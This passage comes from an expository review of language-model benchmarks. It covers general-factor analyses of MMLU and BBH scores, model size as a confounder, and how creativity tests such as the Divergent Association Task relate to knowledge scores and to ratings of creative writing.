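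Their other main evidence comes from nine features of each question's text, including the length of the longest chain of reasoning steps, the distance between grammatically linked words, the rarity of the vocabulary and the share of words that name particular people, places or things. Together these features explained 3.57% of the variance in difficulty. A text encoder, which converts the whole question and its options into numbers, explained about 12.7%, and the subject alone explained 13.5%. So most of what makes an MMLU question hard cannot be detected from its wording, at least with these methods, and the nine features are a poor way to tell whether the difficulty lies in recall or in reasoning.

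Paquin and Jain also checked whether each feature affects difficulty differently in STEM than in other subjects. Because questions in the same subject resemble one another, they think the effective sample size is closer to the 57 subjects than to the 14,042 questions. After correcting for this and for making nine comparisons, they found only one remaining difference, which was that STEM questions with a higher density of named things were harder, while density made no difference in other subjects. They suggest that models use names as constraints to reason with in STEM and as memory cues elsewhere. This is plausible, but they did not observe models retrieving anything from memory.

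Of the top 50 models by MMLU average, 11 (22%) fell outside the top 50 when ranked on STEM questions alone, while only four did when ranked on non-STEM questions. Rankings based on fewer questions are noisier, whatever the subject. When Paquin and Jain ranked models on random sets of questions as large as the STEM set, 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out on average. When they used random groups of whole subjects instead, 22.4% did. Ranking on STEM therefore changes the top 50 no more than ranking on a random group of subjects, and Paquin and Jain do not treat the 22% as evidence of a separate ability.

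Similarly, their finding that stronger models lose more accuracy as STEM questions require longer chains of reasoning was weaker than it first appeared. The correlation between a model's ability and its sensitivity to reasoning depth was −0.77, but simulated models with no such tendency produced −0.90, because a weak model already scoring near chance has little accuracy left to lose. When the formula accounted for this lower limit, a small effect remained. One standard deviation of extra depth lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.30 for a model of average ability and by 0.39 for a model one unit higher in ability.

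After these checks, it is still true that STEM and non-STEM questions do not measure exactly the same thing, and that the average leans towards non-STEM because 78% of the questions are non-STEM. Even with equal numbers of questions, rankings by the average followed non-STEM accuracy slightly more closely. But these results do not show that MMLU mainly measures retrieval. The experiment in which step-by-step reasoning barely raised MMLU scores is better evidence for that.

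Language models' scores on quite different tests are correlated, as people had noticed well before Paquin and Jain's study. A correlation of 0.965 therefore doesn't prove that recall and reasoning are one ability either.

### Factor analysis and the general factor

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. A test's loading on a factor describes how strongly its scores follow that factor. Researchers attribute any variation the factors don't explain to error or to something specific to the test. If two tests share a single factor, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The calculation uses only the scores, so researchers name each factor by looking at which tests load strongly on it, and their interpretation can be wrong.

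Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis, but it does not model error separately. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

In people, scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor, which psychologists call *g*, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in this sense describes the correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. A group of weak models could therefore have a very strong general factor.

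Early studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. It found three factors, named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which together explained 82% of the variance. MMLU loaded on reasoning (0.64) and comprehension (0.45). With so few models, the fit was poor. The names are also debatable, because two of the strongest loadings on "reasoning" came from a test of social bias and a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

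Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data, with 591 models and 12 tests. They expected the scores to reflect four abilities from a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. A statistical model with these four abilities did not give an interpretable result. The scores acceptably fitted a model with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined.

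The average correlation between Ilić and Gignac's tests was 0.73, well above the human figure. This is partly because nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, and the three knowledge tests were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Oddly, the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions from MMLU. Ilić and Gignac had assigned one set to reasoning and the other to mathematical knowledge. They did not settle whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

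Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, aimed more to forecast scores than to explain them. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models on MMLU and tests of common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. Within a family of models trained by the same recipe, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The researchers used these components, with data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, to predict accurately how GPT-4 would do on much more complex tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

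That is good evidence for the weaker of the two claims about aggregate scores, that they predict other abilities. But the main component rises so regularly with computing power that the tests may correlate only because some models are bigger than others.

### Model size as a common cause

Suppose twelve models take a trivia quiz and write stories that a judge marks out of 100. Four of the models are small, four are medium and four are large. The table gives each model's quiz mark, followed by its story mark.

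| Size | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 35, 25 | 35, 35 |
| Medium | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| Large | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 75, 65 | 75, 75 |

Across all twelve models, the quiz and story marks correlate at 0.91, but only because size raises both. Within each size group, the correlation is exactly zero. Among the four large models, for example, the two with 65 on the quiz average 70 for their stories, and so do the two with 75. A principal component analysis of all twelve models would still find one component with 96% of the variance, which someone might well call general ability.

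A buyer could rely on the quiz to choose between a small model and a large one, but it would not help them choose between two large ones. Model size is a confounder, meaning that it influences both scores and so makes them correlate.

Kearns argues that this is largely what has happened with the general factor. In an ordinary factor analysis of scores from 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. A curve based on model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns calls the factor a proxy for size because it tracks size even though the analysis contained no information about size.

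To separate the two, Kearns built the structured capabilities model. The method corrects each task score B for its guessing rate c and converts it to log((B − c)/(1 − B)), which turns the usual S-shaped relationship between ability and score into a straight line. It treats each hidden capability as depending partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a language model. Task scores depend on these capabilities, plus an error for each task. Because the method includes size explicitly, no factor has to stand in for it.

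In this version, three factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning (as in detecting sarcasm), and keeping track of many steps. The last appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

The results support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version that converted the scores but left size out, and its main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included. This suggests that the conversion, rather than the addition of size, broke up the dominant factor. The method also allowed the new factors to correlate with one another, so a general factor could still underlie them, and all three still rose with size. The new method predicted withheld tasks with a smaller average error than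 Ruan and colleagues' approach, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Adding size did improve the balance between fit and complexity, by two standard measures.

A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more convincing. The average rank correlation between BBH tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains. Some of the rest probably comes from the amount and quality of the training data, which parameter count doesn't capture.

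*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern with a broader set of tests. It compares six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks include BBH and MMLU-Pro. A structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark did best overall. The study links about 40% of the variance in scores to model size and about 9% to who submitted the model, which also covers differences in documentation and training.

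Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries on such leaderboards are slight modifications of the same few models, so the results look more precise than they are. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models, for example, cover only 50 combinations of family and size.

If larger models have more of some broad ability, they have it because of their size, so adjusting for size also removes part of that ability from the comparison. In the imaginary table, size acts on the two skills separately because the example was built that way. In real models, size might improve each skill separately, or it might improve one underlying ability that all the skills use. We cannot distinguish these possibilities by adjusting for size.

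### Many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, accepted a single scale as an approximation and tried to see how much it could explain. Their formula is a relative of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the two-parameter formula, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale if enough other models were tested on both. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The estimated capability was 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65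 for GPT-5. Epoch AI keeps a rescaled version up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A single number per model explained, on average, 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also explained 85% of the variation in models' time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long people need for the task. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median benchmark explained 62% of the variation in time horizons. A score pooled from many tests therefore predicts performance on long tasks better than a typical single test does.

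Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Their scale also depends on which benchmarks exist. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the weight of its questions, even if the models stayed the same.

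### What a high correlation can show

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The higher correlation within categories is consistent with discriminant validity, but the difference is small.

Differences in release date inflate these figures, as do differences in model size. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks whose results span a long period correlate more strongly. A table that includes models from both 2023 and 2026 will show wide agreement between benchmarks because developers improved models at nearly everything in between.

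Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

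If benchmark scores rise together because they reflect a general ability, a model with better exam scores should also write better stories, even if nobody trained it to. If they rise together because developers work on many skills at once, the model would write better stories only if its developer had worked on stories too.

Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world, in which benchmark scores correlate because developers train models for many skills at once. The evidence comes from the component that remains after accounting for general capability, which Epoch AI nicknames "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and most of them are Claude models. This fits Anthropic's known focus on coding, which apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component is only borderline significant.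 A better test would check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for still follow general capability. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, though, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for it.

If two tests are reliable and models' scores on each vary widely, a low correlation between them means that they measure largely different things. In Kearns's data, two BBH tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and working out who is telling the truth, had a correlation of just 0.11. Unless most models were guessing on one of them, the BBH average combines two abilities that are only weakly related.

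A general factor describes only the tests it was computed from. None of the tests that Burnell, Ilić, Ruan, Kearns and their co-authors analysed was designed to reward originality, so their factors cannot show whether creative performance rises and falls with the other scores. If researchers extracted a general factor of creativity from models of very different sizes, model size and date would affect that factor too. A correlation between knowledge scores and creative scores is much more informative among models of similar size, age and training, where neither score can be higher merely because a model is bigger or newer.

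## Correlations between knowledge scores, creativity tests and creative output

The correlation between knowledge and creativity in language models depends on how researchers measure creativity. Some give models the short tests that psychologists use on people, while others rate the stories and ideas that models produce. MMLU-Pro scores correlate strongly with some of these measures and negatively with others.

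### Four tests made for people

The Alternate Uses Task and the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking both measure divergent thinking. In the Alternate Uses Task, a person thinks of as many uses as possible for a common object, such as a brick. According to *What Enables Novel Thoughts?*, a typical scoring scheme covers the number of ideas and how novel, useful and creative they are. The Torrance tests are a broader, standardised set of open-ended tasks, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event or completing an unfinished drawing. Human raters score the responses.

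The Remote Associates Test (RAT) measures convergent thinking. The test-taker sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". In *The Risky Side of Creativity*, people had 15 seconds for each of 30 problems from a published pool of 144.

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) is the newest of the four and the easiest to mark. The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program usually scores the first seven valid ones. The program uses a word embedding, which gives every word a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, based on which words appear near it in a large body of text. The cosine between two positions is close to 1 if the words occur in similar contexts and close to 0 if they have little to do with each other. For n words, the score is

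DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × the sum of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over all i ≠ j

The score is 100 times the average distance between two words on the list. Suppose someone names "cat", "dog" and "volcano", with invented cosines of 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.15 for cat and volcano, and 0.10 for dog and volcano. The distances are then 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, which add up to 1.95. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the sum is 3.90, and the score is 100/6 × 3.90 = 65. If the person had written "justice" instead of "dog", with cosines of 0.10 to "cat" and 0.05 to "volcano", the distances would be 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the score would be 90.

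The DAT's formula doesn't measure whether the words are useful for anything, so the test covers the novelty half of the definition of creativity and leaves out appropriateness. In Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), its lead designer, the psychologist Jay Olson, describes it as measuring "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

Even in people, tests of divergent thinking predict creative achievement only weakly. *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. DAT scores correlate with Alternate Uses scores at about 0.32 to 0.51. But in two meta-analyses, Alternate Uses scores correlated with self-reported creative achievement at only 0.17 and 0.22, which means the two share about 3% to 5% of their variance. Self-reports are a rough measure of achievement,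 so the true link may be somewhat stronger.

The two sets of correlations also cannot be combined to infer a third. If one test correlates with a second at 0.5, and the second correlates with achievement at 0.2, the first test's correlation with achievement could be strongly positive, zero or negative.

### How models compare with people on these tests

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the DAT when it always chose the most probable next word, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above the human average. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) compared 151 people with 151 separate GPT-4 sessions. The people averaged 76.95 on the DAT and GPT-4 averaged 84.56.

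Hubert and colleagues also used the Alternate Uses Task, with a fork and a rope, and two Torrance-type questions, one about what would happen if people no longer slept and the other about what would happen if they walked on their hands. They told each GPT-4 session to give as many answers as one human participant had given, so that GPT-4 could not score higher just by giving more answers. GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants for originality on all four prompts. For the rope, GPT-4 averaged 0.79 and the participants averaged 0.68.

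These results need careful reading because the scoring did not penalise far-fetched uses that would not work. A program scored originality as the distance in an embedding between the prompt and the response, and the Alternate Uses instructions told everyone that ideas did not have to be practical or realistic. The 151 GPT-4 sessions also all came from one model, while the human responses came from 151 different people. GPT-4's DAT scores had half the spread of the human scores (a standard deviation of 3.05 against 6.13).

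*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B both outscored people on the DAT in a later study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026). In scores published by Schapiro and colleagues, the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 81.2 on the DAT, above the average of Hubert and colleagues' human participants. The same model scored 12% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would achieve, and solved none of the 30 RAT problems.

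Nakajima and colleagues checked the DAT by giving it to a procedure with no creative ability, which drew ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary-like database. They repeated this 500 times. No family of models beat the random lists at any temperature they tried (temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words). The standard embedding tends to exaggerate the distance of rare words, and they scored the words with a newer one. Most models got higher scores when the prompt just told them to maximise the DAT score.

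Schapiro and colleagues also wrote a greedy algorithm for the test, one that makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead. It starts with a random word and builds a list using only the distances in the embedding. It scores 94.1, while Claude Opus 4.6, among the best models in the study, averaged 89.7.

A person cannot calculate cosines, so someone who does well on the DAT has probably had to search widely through memory for unrelated ideas. A model could do that too, but it could also have memorised a list of distant words or learned something like the greedy algorithm. Schapiro and colleagues draw a comparison with the digit span test, in which people repeat back strings of numbers. The test is a reasonable part of an intelligence test for people, whose working memory is limited, but it would reveal very little about a computer. Researchers need to test models to establish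 whether the DAT measures anything useful in them.

### The conditional DAT

Nakajima and colleagues tried to restore appropriateness as a criterion with their Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT). The model is given a cue word and has to name ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible but still relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony", "aggregate" and "coalition". The test used 539 cues.

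Novelty is the DAT score of the list. Appropriateness is 100 × (1 + cos(cue, word)), averaged over the words. A model qualifies only if its average appropriateness is significantly higher than that of random nouns, which rules out the random lists. Its final score is its average novelty. The smaller and faster models generally scored highest, while the larger ones gave words that were closer to the cue and less varied. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that instruction tuning and safety training make models more conservative, but they did not test this.

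Their conclusion that smaller models often show the most creativity depends heavily on the scoring rule. Every model passed the appropriateness check at every temperature, so the check did not affect the ranking. Once a model scores above random nouns on appropriateness, it gains nothing by choosing more fitting words, but it can gain novelty by choosing words less related to the cue. In Schapiro and colleagues' results on the same test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 73.1 for novelty and GPT-4o scored 65.1, but GPT-4o's words were closer to the cues, with an appropriateness of 144.5 against 132.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo counts as more creative only if its extra eight points of novelty matter more than the lost relevance.

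Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between novelty and adherence to the cue, and plot both. They collected 99 lists from 11 people for comparison. The smaller models were closer to people in novelty, and many of the larger ones followed the cue more strictly than people did. However, 99 lists are too few to settle which balance is closer to people's.

### MMLU-Pro and creative output

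Schapiro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether knowledge scores are related to creative output. They compared test scores for 55 instruction-tuned models from ten developers with results on seven existing benchmarks of creative output, and also compared those results with MMLU-Pro scores.

Three of the benchmarks test writing. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' responses. Votes on creative writing prompts determine the models' Elo ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. EQ-Bench Creative Writing has 32 prompts meant to challenge models in areas such as humour and romance. A Claude Sonnet model compares the responses in pairs, using nine criteria. Mazur Creative Writing asks for short stories that include required elements such as characters, objects and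 motives, and several models grade each story using about 18 questions.

The other four benchmarks cover more than writing. Kombine tests combinatorial creativity, which means forming new ideas by combining existing ones. LiveIdeaBench scores scientific ideas. NoveltyBench and Hivemind measure output diversity, or how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt repeatedly.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Models | 95% interval |
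|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Writing, by user votes | 0.87 | 40 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| EQ-Bench | Writing, by a model judge | 0.77 | 27 | 0.55 to 0.89 |
| Kombine | Combinatorial creativity | 0.61 | 18 | 0.20 to 0.84 |
| Mazur | Writing, by model judges | 0.47 | 18 | 0.00 to 0.77 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Scientific ideas | 0.18 | at least 22 | −0.26 to 0.56 |
| NoveltyBench | Output diversity | −0.32 | at least 24 | −0.64 to 0.10 |
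| Hivemind | Output diversity | −0.59 | 21 | −0.81 to −0.21 |

The counts for EQ-Bench and Mazur are the numbers of models with both scores in the published data. The intervals come from the usual formula for a correlation. At the 5% level, the correlations for Arena, EQ-Bench, Kombine and Hivemind are significant, and the one for Mazur is borderline. The correlations for LiveIdeaBench and NoveltyBench are not significant, so either could be zero. All the intervals are probably too narrow, because many of these models belong to the same few families.

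Models that score higher on MMLU-Pro tend to write stories that users prefer, but they also tend to give more similar answers when asked the same thing again. Both story quality and variety are aspects of creativity, so no single correlation could describe how knowledge relates to creativity in general.

The rows are not strictly comparable because each uses a different set of models. The 40 models in the Arena row have MMLU-Pro scores from 22% (Llama 3.2 3B) to 89% (Claude Opus 4.6), while those in the Mazur row range only from 62% to 87%. A wider range of scores tends to produce a higher correlation, so part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.47 may come from the choice of models.

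The Arena correlation does not come entirely from the gap between very weak and very strong models. Among the fourteen models that score above 80% on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between MMLU-Pro scores and Arena writing ratings, calculated from the published scores, is still about 0.75. However, those fourteen differ in age and developer, and MMLU-Pro can be a very poor guide to which of two models will have the higher writing rating. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 87% on MMLU-Pro, but their writing ratings are 1376 and 1462, which means users should prefer Claude's response about 62% of the time. GPT-4.1 scores only 82% on MMLU-Pro but has a higher writing rating than GPT-5.

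### Two readings of the 0.87

The Arena correlation may simply mean that knowledge scores predict which models' writing people will like. A writer draws on vocabulary, facts and a sense of how different kinds of text work, and a model with more of these has more to write with. Someone choosing a model for fiction based only on MMLU-Pro scores would do much better than someone choosing at random.

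Or the votes may mostly reward general capability. Arena's creative writing ratings correlate with its overall ratings at 0.98, partly because the overall ratings include the writing votes. Even so, users rank models on creative writing almost exactly as they rank them on everything else. If voters were responding mainly to originality, at least a few models would probably be rated much higher or lower on writing than on other tasks. A voter also sees a model's story only once and can't tell that the model gives other users much the same plot.

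The two readings can both be true, and a buyer could use the prediction either way. But if the votes reflect general capability, they don't isolate creativity, so we can't conclude from the 0.87 correlation that MMLU-Pro measures creativity. It would be closer to a correlation between two measures of overall quality.

Release dates probably inflate the 0.87 correlation, as they do other correlations between benchmarks. Schapiro and colleagues found that writing scores rose by 1.22 standard deviations a year while output diversity fell by 0.47, so release dates may also explain part of diversity's negative correlation with MMLU-Pro.

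### Validity, specificity and the limit that links them

Psychologists face a similar difficulty with people, because divergent thinking correlates with general intelligence at up to 0.37. They usually remove the effect of intelligence before claiming that a test measures creativity. Schapiro and colleagues do the same for models and report two figures for each creativity test.

The researchers define validity as the correlation between the creativity test and a benchmark of creative output. To measure specificity, they first remove general capability, represented by MMLU-Pro, from the benchmark scores. They fit a straight line that predicts each model's benchmark score from its MMLU-Pro score, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. The difference is the residual, which is positive for a model that writes better than its MMLU-Pro score predicts. Specificity is the correlation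 between the creativity test and these residuals.

Let v be the test's validity, R the benchmark's correlation with MMLU-Pro, and a the test's own correlation with MMLU-Pro. When R is positive,

specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

For Arena writing, R is 0.87 and √(1 − R²) is 0.49. A hypothetical test that correlates at 0.62 with the writing ratings and at 0.65 with MMLU-Pro would have a specificity of (0.62 − 0.65 × 0.87) / 0.49, or about 0.11. A second test that correlates at only 0.49 with the ratings, but at 0.34 with MMLU-Pro, would have a specificity of about 0.39. Although the second test is worse at predicting the ratings overall, it is better at predicting the part of the ratings that MMLU-Pro doesn't predict.

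The three correlations also constrain one another. If a test follows the writing ratings closely, and the ratings follow MMLU-Pro closely, the test cannot be far from MMLU-Pro. Schapiro and colleagues prove that for any test,

|specificity| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

The proof uses the fact that, among three variables, any two correlations limit the third. Given v and R, the smallest possible value of a is vR − √((1 − R²)(1 − v²)). Putting that value into the formula for specificity gives the upper limit.

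With R = 0.87, a test that predicted Arena writing ratings perfectly (v = 1) would have a specificity of at most 0.49, because it would also reproduce the large part of the ratings that MMLU-Pro already predicts. A test that captured only the remaining part would have a specificity of 1 but a validity of just 0.49. No creativity test can therefore score near 1 on both validity and specificity for Arena ratings, and a researcher who picks tests by their raw correlation with Arena votes will tend to pick tests of general capability. For NoveltyBench, R is −0.32, so a perfectly valid test could have a specificity of 0.95.

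### Which creativity tests add anything

The RAT behaves much like the first imaginary test. Its correlations with the three writing benchmarks are 0.62, 0.44 and 0.51, all significant, but its specificity is only 0.08 to 0.28 and never significant. On Kombine, the correlation falls from 0.58 to 0.14. Once a researcher knows a model's MMLU-Pro score, its RAT score adds little information. This seems natural, because a model that solves "cottage, swiss, cake" has to know the phrases "cottage cheese" and "Swiss cheese" and then find the word they share. The problems also come from a published list, and strong models such as GPT-4.1 now answer 97% of them correctly.

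The DAT does better than its weaknesses would suggest. It is the only test with significant validity and specificity on all three writing benchmarks.

| Writing benchmark | DAT validity | DAT specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| EQ-Bench | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mazur | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On Mazur, specificity is higher than validity. This can happen when a test has little to do with general capability, because removing the effect of capability from the benchmark scores then removes mostly variation that the test doesn't predict.

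So the DAT, which asks for a list of unrelated nouns, gives some information about how well a model writes that its exam score doesn't. Nobody has shown why. Schapiro and colleagues point out that only a general capacity for distant association should help with stories, not a memorised list or a learned algorithm. But differences between developers might also explain the link. A company that works hard on style and tone could improve both its models' stories and their range of vocabulary, without either one causing the other.

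The results also depend on MMLU-Pro, which is an incomplete stand-in for general capability. Results from another test, the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE), show how much. The model starts from a word such as "rock" and writes a chain of 20 associations (stone, pebble, beach, sand and so on), each prompted only by the word before it. The score is the average distance of each word from all the earlier ones. PACE has the highest validity on writing, between 0.71 and 0.76. After Schapiro and colleagues removed the effect of MMLU-Pro scores, PACE kept a significant specificity of 0.41 on Arena and 0.52 on Mazur.

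An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, controlled for both MMLU-Pro and Arena's overall rating. PACE's correlation with creative writing then fell from about 0.73 to about 0.15, and that version described PACE as effectively a proxy for general capability. With both controls, however, R for Arena writing rises to 0.98, so even a perfectly valid test could have a specificity of at most 0.20. Neither choice of controls is clearly right, because MMLU-Pro alone probably leaves some general capability in the residuals, while adding the overall Arena rating may also remove some real writing ability.

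No test predicted more than one kind of creative output well. PACE correlated with Kombine at 0.70, but its specificity there was 0.22. It was also the only existing test to correlate significantly with scientific ideas (0.44, across 25 models), and that correlation did not hold after the control either. However, with 20 to 22 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest link between these tests and scientific ideas.

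### One good list, forty times over

None of the tests predicted output diversity. This is odd for the DAT, since its instructions are to list words that are as different as possible. Its correlation was 0.30 with Hivemind and 0.06 with NoveltyBench, and both were close to zero after controlling for MMLU-Pro.

The reason is fairly clear from the models' answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score in the study, but it included "quasar" in 39 of 40 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "justice" in all 40, even at a very high temperature. Each list contains words that are far apart in meaning, but each model gives nearly the same list every time. Schapiro and colleagues distinguish *point creativity*, the ability to produce one response that connects distant things, from *distributional creativity*, the ability to keep producing different responses. They expect the two to correlate in people and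 call the mismatch in models "jagged creativity".

Instruction tuning appears to raise a model's DAT score while making its responses less varied. Schapiro and colleagues gave the DAT to five base models, as a text to complete, and to the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of distinct words a model used across its 40 responses from 296 to 97. Comparing each tuned model with its own base model gives stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, although five pairs are not many.

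In a comparison like Hubert and colleagues', 151 people who each name ten words produce 151 different attempts, some of them dull. One model taking the test 151 times may score higher on average but produce far fewer ideas across all its lists. The average DAT score can't reflect this because the formula only compares words within the same list.

### A test designed to predict scientific ideas

In the May 2026 version, Schapiro and colleagues also proposed their own test, the Divergent Remote Association Test (DRAT). The model receives four unrelated words, such as "heartbeat", "oscillator", "pipeline" and "topology", and names ten very different nouns that could apply metaphorically to all of them. A program keeps only the nouns that are closer to at least one of the four words than 90% of random nouns are. The score is the average distance between the remaining nouns, or zero if fewer than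 three remain.

In their example, a list beginning "river, symphony, skeleton" scores 82. A list of words like "rhythm, pulse, flow" scores 71 because the words are too similar, and one beginning "sunrise, thunderbolt, maze" scores zero because none of its words passes the relevance check.

Across 21 models, the DRAT correlated with LiveIdeaBench at 0.57, and its specificity was about 0.5. The DAT and the RAT together explained only 1% of the variation in the idea scores, and adding the DRAT raised that to 29%. Schapiro and colleagues concluded that a test must demand divergent and convergent thinking at the same time to predict scientific ideas.

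The evidence is too weak for that. The result depended on using four words from a list of scientific terms. The correlation was 0.18 with two scientific terms and 0.24 with four words from a general vocabulary. Since only one of several designs produced the result, and only 21 models were tested, it could well be due to chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged exactly zero on the DRAT, GPT-5 averaged 17, and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano averaged 69. Since a list that passes the relevance check typically scores 70 or more, GPT-5 must have failed the check on most of the word sets. The DRAT therefore seems to measure mainly how often a model's nouns stay close to the given words in an embedding. The prompt asks for metaphors, but the check may reject good ones, because a good metaphor can be a word that seldom appears near the thing it describes.

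### Training on a word game

All of these correlations compare finished models, so they can't show how deliberately raising one score would affect the other. In a relevant experiment, *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on a simplified version of Codenames. In this game, one player gives a single clue word that should lead teammates to certain words on a board and away from the others. For example, "platform" could connect "chair", "altar" and "stage". Players need divergent thinking to find such a clue and convergent thinking to check it against the rest of the board.

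Scoring the game also doesn't require a human judge. A separate model guesses from the clue, and the reward is the share of target words it finds, minus both the share of wrong words it picks and the share of its guesses that are not on the board. If it finds three of four targets and picks one of four wrong words, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The models also practised guessing from clues, with the same scoring.

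After training on 3,680 examples, the model with 8 billion parameters improved on eight of ten creativity benchmarks and scored slightly lower on reasoning. The two smaller models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, improved substantially on reasoning but scored lower on the same creativity benchmarks.

Creativity and reasoning scores therefore moved in opposite directions at all three sizes. That fits the "contingent" case Epoch AI describes, in which scores rise together across commercial models because developers work on many abilities at once. But the three models come from one family, and the 8-billion-parameter model's creativity gains were modest, so the reversal between the smaller models and the larger one may not hold for other models.

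## Ratings of creative work by people and by models

Most of the benchmarks of creative output rely on users or model judges to decide which responses are good. Errors in those decisions affect every correlation with MMLU-Pro, so it matters how well the judges agree with one another and with people.

Stories cannot be graded with an answer key. Two excellent stories about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter may have no other event in common, and a story that closely matched a reference answer would not be novel.

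### Expert consensus

Psychologists usually score creative work with the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile described in 1982. Several experts in a field independently rate the same set of works without a list of criteria. The researcher averages their ratings and reports how closely the experts agree. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, a 2025 study that applied the technique to models, notes that the judges need practical expertise in the field. The judges also rate each poem against the others in the set, so its score is a poor guide to how it would rate among better poems.

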